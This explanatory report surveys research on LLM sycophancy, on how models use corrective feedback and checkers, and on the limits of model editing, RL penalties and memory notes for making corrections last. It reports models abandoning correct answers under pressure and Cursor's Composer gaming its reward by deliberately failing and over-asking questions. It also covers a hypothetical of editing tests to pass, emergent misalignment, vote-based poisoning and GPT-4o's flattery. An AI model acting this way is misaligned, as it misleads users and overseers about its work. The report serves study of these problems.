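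Models from later in 2026 differ just as widely. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up roofs and bridges. Each model tried to solve the problems itself. In a separate run, it received a student's correct solution, which the student insisted was wrong because friends, professors and the answer key all had a different result. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50.0%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 95.5% of the problems, confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions.

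When the student only asked "Is my work correct?" about a solution with one inserted mistake, each of the same models caught the mistake and named the right step at least 90% of the time. The rejections of correct work are harder to interpret. A conflicting answer key would be evidence of an error, so the student was doing more than objecting, and the disputed work was the student's, not the model's. The student also never asked neutrally about correct work, so some of the rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure.

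In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each exchange with the user's objection and, as a control, without it, to isolate the objection's effect. On moral questions, they found almost no relation between how much a model shifted when users stated the opposite opinion and how much it shifted when they merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini, for example, switched its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute.

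They also ran arithmetic problems, where a change of answer is either a correction or a mistake. Without an objection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies. After most of the polite objections, it did so in 70% to 91%, and those replies ended on the correct side 85% to 94% of the time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any work. When a user stated the opposite view with fair confidence, 98% of its replies without visible calculation changed sides, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. A single "flip rate" would combine the two behaviours. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, as reporting sycophancy in about 58% of cases, but most of those changes were from wrong to right.

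A short limit on replies can also make a model look more sycophantic than it is. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B fixed 12.3% of its wrong answers and lost 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy barely changed. With 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43.2% and lost 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Blind switching would fix a third of the wrong answers and lose every right one, so it can't explain these results. But the model had to give its first answer without written reasoning, so the challenge was its first chance to work the problem out. A neutral request to think it over might have helped as much.

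### When the user names an answer

When a model has to recall a fact, just telling it that it is wrong does very little. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of the errors, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. More reasoning can fix a slip on questions like Lee's, which gave the model options to choose from and something to reason about, but it can't supply a fact that isn't in the weights.

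When a model adopts the user's right answer, that doesn't show it recognised the answer as right, because models also abandoned many right answers when the user suggested a plausible wrong one. Gupta and colleagues compared objections that named an answer with otherwise identical objections that didn't. Small open models gave the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection named it.

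A model can abandon a correct answer when it is shown an argument for a wrong one. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, had seven models write arguments for wrong options on a multiple-choice test. In a new session, they showed each model its own arguments after it had answered correctly. They applied no social pressure and remarked only that the reasoning supported another choice. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than one-sentence arguments. Telling the models that they had written the arguments themselves raised the rate by another 7 points on average. Reasoning modes were switched off throughout, so the models had little opportunity to check what they read.

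Training a model only to resist pressure can make it less likely to correct itself when given evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep right answers when a user suggested wrong ones. On a fact-checking task, this reduced the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave up by 33 percentage points. But when the model was wrong and received a passage with the correct information, it corrected itself about 50 percentage points less often. Training on both behaviours improved both on three of the four question sets for this model, but on only one of the four for Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure fairly well before the training.

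Lee found the same problem when changing Qwen3-4B's hidden states directly. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to them reduced the share of right answers the model gave up from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had no room to reason in that test. With short replies, giving up right answers and correcting wrong ones both seemed to come from a general readiness to switch, but Lee found no sign of this shared tendency when the models could finish their reasoning. If that holds for larger models, letting a model work through an objection is a better remedy than training it to stand firm.

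### Good feedback that fails

A user who tells a model it is wrong may be mistaken. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving models feedback from a source that had the right answer. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full worked solution if there was one, and explained the error. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model being tested then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context, for up to ten rounds. Accuracy could not fall between rounds because models retried only the problems they had got wrong.

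The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, on nine tasks from trivia to competition maths. Accuracy rose for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which was the score a model would get if it used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on the AIME 2024 competition and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

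Explanations helped the models much more than being told only that an answer was wrong. After ten rounds of "The answer is wrong!", Llama 4 Maverick had solved about 47% of the AIME problems, compared with 73% after ten rounds of explanations. The models made surprisingly poor use of the simpler feedback. On a question with four options, ruling out each rejected option leads to the right one by the fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

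Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes:

- **Confidence.** Models that assigned higher probabilities to their first answers were no more resistant to feedback.
- **Familiarity.** Resistance did not depend on how popular the people and things in a question were, judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages.
- **Length of the problem.** The number of reasoning steps made little difference.
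- **The questions themselves.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

They also tried to get the models to give different answers. Adding randomness in each round helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The cause of this shortfall remains unknown.

For the two Claude models, another model sorted the problems that remained unsolved, and its labels agreed with human ones 96% of the time. It attributed 63% to 100% of these problems, depending on the task, to the Claude model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. "Resistance" may be a misleading name for some of these failures. No model scored above 20% on a task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, and explaining the faulty step does little to help a model that can't carry out the correct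 one. The models are also from early 2025, but newer ones still have trouble with some valid corrections. In *ReFormBench* (2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received explicit corrections to the format of their output. They scored between 34% and 65% on its measure of sustained correction, though the benchmark's designers had selected difficult tasks.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on maths and logic questions. When a model answered wrongly, they showed it its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Many of the hints were too general or illogical, and some merely continued the text of the problem.

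They argue that a model that can't explain its error with the answer in view is unlikely to do so without it. That is reasonable, but the average gain of 4.4 points makes the result look worse than it is, because it includes questions the models had already answered correctly. A model that starts at 60% and gains 4.4 points has fixed 11% of its errors. The limits of 256 to 2,048 tokens in this part of the experiment may also have cut short the three reasoning models in the group. On the other hand, the experiment didn't compare these results with a plain second attempt, which might have fixed some of the same errors without a hint.

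### Attempt, check, repair

With a tool, the exchange can run as a loop without a person. The model writes an attempt, a separate program checks it, and software adds the result to the context. If the attempt fails, the model tries again. The loop continues until an attempt passes or the loop reaches a set limit, even if the model insists that it was right.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) described an early general system that let a model look up its claims with a search engine or run its programs in a code interpreter. The model then wrote a critique based on the results and revised its answer. Critiques written without the tools brought little improvement.

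How much a search engine helps a model correct its errors depends on what the search finds. In Tran's experiments, one retrieved sentence repaired 67% to 76% of persistent trivia errors if it contained the right answer. Sentences without the answer repaired at most 16%, and in the worst case they led a model to abandon 70% of its right answers.

Formal proof offers much stronger checks. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. If a step fails, the error message gives its position and often what was left to prove. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that Lin, Tang and colleagues released in 2025, learned to use these messages to repair its proofs. On MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in formal language, its largest version solved 88.1% of the problems with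 32 attempts at each. With up to two rounds of repair per attempt, it solved 90.4%. Repair thus removed about a fifth of the failures, while raising the maximum output per attempt from 32,000 tokens to about 40,000.

A loop that stops at the first proof Lean accepts can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Oracle labels gave some early experiments the same protection, but Lean can also confirm a proof that nobody has seen before.

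A language model is a poor substitute for a formal proof checker. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested how well models judge formal proofs in which researchers had planted five kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy ranged from 52% to 78% depending on the kind of error, and GPT-5.2's ranged from 34% to 52%.

### What a checker can miss

A check guarantees only what it tests. If a program compiles, it follows the rules of the programming language, but it may still compute the wrong thing. If it passes its unit tests, it is right for the inputs in those tests. Suppose a model has to write a function that multiplies two numbers, and the tests are 2 × 2 = 4 and 0 × 0 = 0. A function that adds the numbers passes both but gives 31 for 27 × 4. A model that repairs its code only until the tests pass would stop at this function. If it can edit the tests, it can also make them pass without repairing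 the code.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the theorem as written, which may not be the theorem its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about every number above 5 but accidentally adds the condition that the number is below 3. No number meets both conditions, so any claim about such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a proof that 27 × 4 is 98 for all of them. A slip can also make a true idea unprovable. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the claim that (a − b) + b always equals a is false, and revising the proof cannot make it succeed. Someone still has to check whether the statement expresses the intended claim.

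The tests that researchers use to grade models often reject correct work. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 physics problems. The experts repaired 29 problems and removed one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes a similar review of a test in which AI agents build data pipelines. Correcting the grading program and the reference answers raised one agent's successes from 46 to 66 out of 203. An agent that kept revising until it passed the original checks would have had to spoil correct work.

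## Why is a correction not simply written into the weights?

After a user's objection leads a model to change its answer from 98 to 108, the model behaves for the rest of the conversation as if it had been retrained. For any given token, some change to the weights would have exactly the same effect as the objection. But that change is hypothetical, and making a real one raises problems that correcting the model in conversation avoids: what to train it towards, which weights to change, and what else the change will affect.

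### How far a context acts like an update

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's hidden state, and a feed-forward network then begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix of weights, W. The context reaches W only through the hidden state. Call it v when the objection is absent and v + d when it is present, so that d is the difference the objection makes. With the objection, the multiplication gives

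W(v + d) = Wv + Wd

To get this output without the objection, someone could add a matrix M to the weights, chosen so that (W + M)v = Wv + Wd. This requires Mv = Wd, and one solution is

M = (Wd)vᵀ / |v|²

Here vᵀ is v written as a row, and |v|² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. Multiplying M by v gives Wd × (vᵀv) / |v|², which equals Wd because vᵀv = |v|².

Suppose W is the row (2, 1), v is (1, 2) and the objection shifts v by d = (1, −1). The output is 4 without the objection and 5 with it. The formula gives M = (0.2, 0.4), and the patched weights W + M = (2.2, 1.4) also produce 5 from the unshifted input (1, 2).

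In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that this works for any context and that M is the smallest matrix that does it. They also extend the method to networks with several layers, where each layer needs a second small correction because it adds its input to its output. In a 10-layer network trained on regression problems, the patched version without the context differed from the original with the context by about a millionth. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extend the proof to the designs behind models such as Gemma and Llama. When they patched Google's Gemma 3 and removed the prompt, its output probabilities almost exactly matched those of the original model with the prompt.

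Dherin and colleagues also compared the patches with real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both lowered the error in similar ways, and the changes pointed in similar directions. The researchers showed that each additional token in the context changes the patch by something that looks like a gradient step, but noted that any series of additions to a matrix can be written in that form. They proved that reading the examples equals one step of ordinary gradient descent only for a simplified network with specially chosen weights.

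The hardware never computes M. It multiplies v + d by W and leaves W unchanged in memory. The next morning's conversation contains no objection, so d is zero, which makes M zero too.

Saving M wouldn't help much either, because M depends on the token. In the example, a different token might have v = (2, 1), and the objection might shift it by (0, 0.5). The right output would then be 5.5, but the saved patch gives 5.8. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute their patches for every token the model generated. In a single layer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues did fit one fixed patch to as many as 100 different inputs, and it came close to the context's effect on new inputs too. To get a similar result in a full language model, developers need some form of training, and self-distillation is one candidate.

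### "Wrong" is not a target

Suppose a model answers "27 × 4 =" with 98, the user says "that is wrong", and the model then answers 108. To train on this conversation, a developer has to turn it into a loss. The simplest way is to train the model to predict the whole transcript. But that loss includes −log p(98 | 27 × 4 =), so the update makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, 98, when asked the question alone.

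The developer can leave the wrong answer, 98, out of the loss and train only on the final reply, which gives 108. The update then raises the probability of 108 given the question, the wrong answer and the objection, but that probability was already high. A new conversation contains neither the wrong answer nor the objection, so the update does not directly train the model to answer 108 when it is first asked.

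Training a model on documents that label a false claim as false doesn't reliably stop it from affirming the claim. The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on such documents. One false claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 2024 gold medal in the 100 metres. When asked who would win a race between Sheeran and a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds, the models still picked Sheeran "by a massive margin". Even when the documents also gave the correct information, such as that Noah Lyles had won, the models affirmed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average. A model that read the same documents in its context would presumably have had little trouble recognising that the claims were labelled false.

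Reinforcement learning is another option, because a developer can penalise the answer 98 without supplying a better one. The probability removed from 98 then moves to the other answers. Suppose an update removed 98 entirely and the other answers kept their relative proportions. If 98 had a probability of 0.60, the probability of every other answer would be multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.60) = 2.5. If the correct answer, 108, started at 0.30, it would rise to 0.75, and the correction would have worked. If it started at only 0.01, it would rise to 0.025, and the model would nearly always give some other wrong answer.

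Real updates raise the scores of rare answers less than this calculation suggests. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derived the gradient and found that penalizing an answer raises the score of every alternative in proportion to its current probability. If 88 had a probability of 0.39 and 108 had a probability of 0.01, the score of 88 would rise 39 times as much as the score of 108.

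Penalties work surprisingly well when the model already leans towards the right answer. Zhu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 7,500 competition maths problems, penalising wrong answers and ignoring right ones. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B then solved 94.0% of the test problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it solves with the mode on. Rewarding only its right answers didn't improve it. The researchers conclude that penalties refine what a model knows and don't introduce new behaviour. Rewards, too, only work on answers that the model sometimes gives. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proves this limit for a simplified update.

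A penalty also doesn't single out the mistake, because it applies to every token of an answer, as in DeepSeek-R1's training. If the model wrote 20 × 4 = 80, then 7 × 4 = 18, then 98, the penalty would apply to the correct first step as well as the faulty second one. Training on thousands of attempts offsets this, because the correct step also appears in answers that earn a reward, but one user's objection provides only a single attempt.

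### Where a model keeps a fact

If the user says that the answer is 108, the developer can use 108 as a training target. An ordinary gradient update towards that target can slightly change every weight in the network, including weights unrelated to the correction. To make a more selective change, the developer would have to find where the model stores the fact.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run. The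 most surprising result was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single state brought back 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward networks there mattered much more than attention did.

They concluded that these networks work like a lookup table. The subject's name produces a list of numbers k, the key, and multiplying k by a weight matrix W retrieves facts about the subject. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first searches for an output u that would make the model state the new fact, then changes W so that k retrieves u:

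new W = W + (u − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and including it means the edit disturbs other entries in the table less. Without C, this formula is the same as the one for M, with k in place of v and the desired change u − Wk in place of Wd, but ROME actually overwrites the weights.

The researchers tested it by inserting thousands of false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a stricter test because the model can't have partly learned them already. The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it kept the right answer for neighbours, which are similar subjects that the edit should not affect, such as other physicists.

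| Method | New answer, same wording | New answer, other wording | Right answer kept for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changed the model's answers about similar subjects too or, when limited in how much it could change the weights, often failed to carry the new fact over to a rephrased question. The editing method ROME largely avoided both problems. According to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), ROME's successor, MEMIT, could insert about a hundred times as many facts as other methods.

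### How far a correction should spread

Answering a rephrased question correctly is the easiest consequence of an edit to get right. Suppose someone edits a model to add the fact that Ann has a second brother, Tom. The model's answers should then also reflect that Tom has a sister, include Tom's children among Ann's nephews and nieces, and stay the same when a question uses Ann's nickname. The edit should not remove Ann's first brother or change her birthplace. RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark, tests both the changes that should follow from an edit and the facts that should stay the same, using six criteria listed in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that edit weights got less than half of the related facts right in the original tests, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

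With 27 × 4, it isn't even clear which facts are related. The error may affect only that product, or it may come from a faulty 7 × 4 that also spoils 17 × 4 and 37 × 4. The user's message doesn't show which, and each would need a different edit. ROME looks up facts by subject name, and Meng and colleagues say they did not study numerical or logical knowledge.

Even for plain facts, the early success rates were too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing for its natural purpose, correcting a model's wrong answers. Earlier tests had supplied the correct tokens as the model answered, which kept one wrong token from leading to another, and had cut the answer off at the right length. Under those conditions, editing seemed to succeed about 96% of the time. When Llama-2-7b-chat had to write its own answers, six editing methods averaged 38.5%. ROME reached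 58.5%, and a version of plain fine-tuning did slightly better, at 61.1%. Two of the more recent methods did worst, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then went on to add wrong ones.

Those figures are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 edits to the same copy, the average success rate was about 10%. A popular chatbot would receive that many corrections very quickly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how repeated edits with ROME and MEMIT damage a model. Each edit slightly disturbs other facts, and the disturbances build up until the model breaks down. With ROME, a single unlucky edit can cause the breakdown.

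### Facts that work in one direction

An edit also tends to work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. Ordinary training has the same weakness, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that when asked who directed that film, the models were no more likely to produce Barrington's name than a random one.

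The loss explains much of this. Training on that sentence raises the probability of the film given the name. The loss has no term for the probability of the name given the film, so that probability could improve only as a side effect.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, directly compared learning from context with learning from fine-tuning, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same invented celebrities. With the whole training set in its context, the model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although random guessing among the four names offered would have been right a quarter of the time. It always chose a name that it had seen during training as the answer to a description.

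The gap isn't always so large. In another test, the researchers built an artificial set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense so that the model couldn't already know them, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. The fine-tuned model then had some success on reversals, perhaps because it could also work out the answer from other facts in the articles. In-context learning did better on most questions, but it was hardly better on categories about which the articles stated only one fact.

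The researchers closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning by having the model read the training documents in its context and write down rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then fine-tuning it on those as well. With this added text, fine-tuning sometimes did better than in-context learning. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and also got much better results on reversals. So the weights can hold a fact in both directions. But the training text has to spell out the conclusions a model draws by itself when it reads the fact in its context, and for a user's correction somebody has to produce that text.

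### What else changes

The two-weight example at the start of this report had nothing else to forget. In a real network, the effect of a correction on some older ability depends on how their gradients relate. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the new example and h for the gradient of the loss on an old one. After a small step of size η against g, the old loss is approximately

new value of old loss = old loss − η(g · h)

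The product g · h multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the correction also lowers the loss on the old example. If it is zero, the old loss stays the same, and if it is negative, the old loss rises. Nothing in the calculation prevents that rise, because the new loss includes only the new example.

When this goes on long enough, a network can lose an earlier ability. Dorovatas and colleagues trace research on this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, back to 1989 and describe it as a persistent challenge for methods that keep updating a single model. The most common protection is to keep examples of the old tasks and mix them into the new training, so that the training loss includes errors on the old tasks again. For a general chatbot, the old tasks include almost everything it can do.

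Training a model on a narrow topic can also change answers it was not meant to change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as broad but uneven misbehaviour on other questions after fine-tuning on narrow material. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers in a general test from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. One mistaken correction is far less than a whole dataset of bad advice, but the result makes it hard to assume that bad training data about money will affect only answers about money.

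### Millions of bits against a fraction of one

Models may learn so much more readily from context because the context gets far more storage. While a model reads, the software stores two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, a key and a value, in the KV cache, which attention uses later. In a footnote to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this cache with the weights of Llama 3 70B.

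The model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes. That makes

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or 320 KB for every token of context. The weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens:

70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The model has 320 KB (about 2.6 million bits) of storage for each token in its context, which is about 35 million times as much as it has for each token in its training data.

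The ratio is correct, but it compares storage space, not what the model has learned. The software computes the whole cache from the text and the fixed weights, and could compute it again. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them, and the 2.6 million bits cached for a token contain no more new information than those 17. The 0.075 bits is an average over 15 trillion training tokens, many of which repeat information found in others. A model need not divide its storage equally among them, and ROME can insert a fact with one small change to a single matrix.

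A provider can't keep every conversation in the cache forever, because at 320 KB per token, a million tokens would take up 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB of the weights. But this ratio doesn't show that a correction can't fit in the weights. Patel, who wants models to learn from their work, expects compressing the cache to help and doesn't consider storage the main obstacle. He suggests that the bottleneck may be the loss function, in which case the problem is again what the model should be trained to do.

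### One model for everyone

Even with a perfect editing method, a provider would have to decide whose corrections to accept. In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". A mistaken correction written into shared weights would reach everyone who uses the model, while one saved as a note stays in one account. *UPSHIFT* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the weights frozen. It condenses the preferences that recur in one user's conversations into a list of numbers, which the software adds to the model's hidden states only for that user's requests.

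Users also make mistakes, and if a user approves a wrong answer, training a model on that approval makes the right answer less likely, just as encouraging a wrong step does in the proof by Wolf and colleagues. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that ordinary users, unlike paid annotators, are not obliged to judge carefully, and it proposes a statistical method for estimating how attentive each user is. Some users are also hostile. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed that one ordinary user's votes could plant lasting false information in a model that learns from feedback, and that this affects everyone who uses the model.

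Even sincere feedback from many people can push a model in a bad direction. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

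In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that OpenAI had used as a reward in training.

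The release began on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Although OpenAI controlled the weights, it made its first urgent correction through the context. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go into the context of every conversation, which it says removed much of the harm. It began restoring the old weights on Monday, and that took about another day.

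### Learning from pooled feedback

Some products do quickly update their models' weights from use. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to these suggestions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

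In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to show it when p is above 25%. The method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, since reactions to an older version's suggestions would describe a different model. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects data and is ready for the next training step within one and a half to two hours. By comparison, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

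The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected. A reward can train the model to do this without a target, because the model can always make no suggestion instead of a bad one.

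Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can be ready every five hours, including the time for tests to check that it hasn't become worse at something else. The model also found ways to exploit the reward. At first, the training discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was making edits less often and changed the reward.

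Testing takes up much of the work elsewhere too. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for a similar feature in its Copilot assistant. It runs each new model on targeted test cases, has its own engineers use it, and tries the most promising models on a small share of real requests.

Tab can learn this way because all its users teach it the same thing, which suggestions are worth showing, and each reaction takes a single keystroke. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's signal as noisy and say they need large batches to see progress, with billions of tokens in each cycle. A programmer who rejects a suggestion because it misnames a function contributes one reaction among hundreds of millions. The next version may be slightly less likely to make similar suggestions, but it won't have learned the right name.

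## How can a correction be made to last?

A developer who wants the model to answer 108 the next morning can save the correction as text and show it to the model again, or find a training step that changes the weights with the same effect the objection had in the conversation. Saving text costs less and is already common, but the memory features of chat products mostly store facts about the user. Saving a correction to an agent's work is harder, because the note has to describe a situation and what to do in it, and the system has to find the note when that situation returns.

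### Rules in a notebook

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested how much such notes help, using Spark, a product of The Memory Company. All three work for the company, which sells memory systems for AI agents.

After each task, the agent receives feedback and writes one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". Spark stores the rule with a title and a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation. For the multiplication, the rule could be "When the user asks for 27 × 4, answer 108", and the question could be "What is 27 times 4?" During a later task, the agent can search Spark for matching rules, which enter the context like any other note. Spark favours rules that agents have rated as useful. The agent can't save anything in the middle of a task, which keeps it from storing a mistake it is confident about.

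The test used 97 customer-service tasks at an imaginary bank. A language model played the customer, the agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents, and a program checked whether the bank's database ended up in the right state. Each model attempted every task four times, finishing one full round before starting the next. The notebook started empty. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Without memory, the agent could still search the bank's documents.

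| Model and notes | Success rate over four attempts (%) | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, notes from verdicts | 10.3 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, notes from solutions | 17.0 | 32 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, notes from solutions | 39.7 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4 | 46 |

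The averages for models reading their own notes include the first round, when the notebook held nothing about the task. In the fourth round, with notes from solutions, Sonnet solved 48 of the 97 tasks and Mistral 23. By then Mistral had received the right sequence of actions after every earlier failure, up to three times per task, but it still failed 74 tasks. To benefit from a note, the agent has to search for it, recognise that it applies and follow it. Mistral didn't do this reliably even after solving a task, which it solved again in the next round only 65% of the time.

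The notes did little for tasks they weren't about. Late in the first round, the notebook already held rules from dozens of other tasks, yet the agents did about as well in that round as without memory (26 tasks against 22 for Sonnet). Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. Similarly, a note about 27 × 4 doesn't help with 27 × 14. Unlike real feedback, the feedback in this experiment contained no errors, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

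The best argument for notes is that another model can read them. In the last experiment, each model worked with a frozen copy of the other's notebook. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own, because Sonnet had solved many more tasks while writing them. Although Mistral was by far the weaker model, its notes also helped Sonnet, which could not have used a change to Mistral's weights.

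### From the second answer to the first

To get 108 without a note, the developer has to train the model. An obvious plan is to train it on conversations that include criticism, in the hope that it will eventually need less criticism. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Llama answered a question, a much larger Qwen model criticised the answer, and Llama tried again. The researchers trained Llama with reinforcement learning, using rewards for both attempts.

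One task was a logic puzzle in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. Before training, Llama solved 5.8% of these puzzles at the first attempt. Training with criticism raised this to 35.2%, but training without any criticism raised it to 37.3%. The model had become better at using criticism, and its first answers were no better for it. (In one other puzzle, criticism did help the first answer a great deal, so this isn't a law.)

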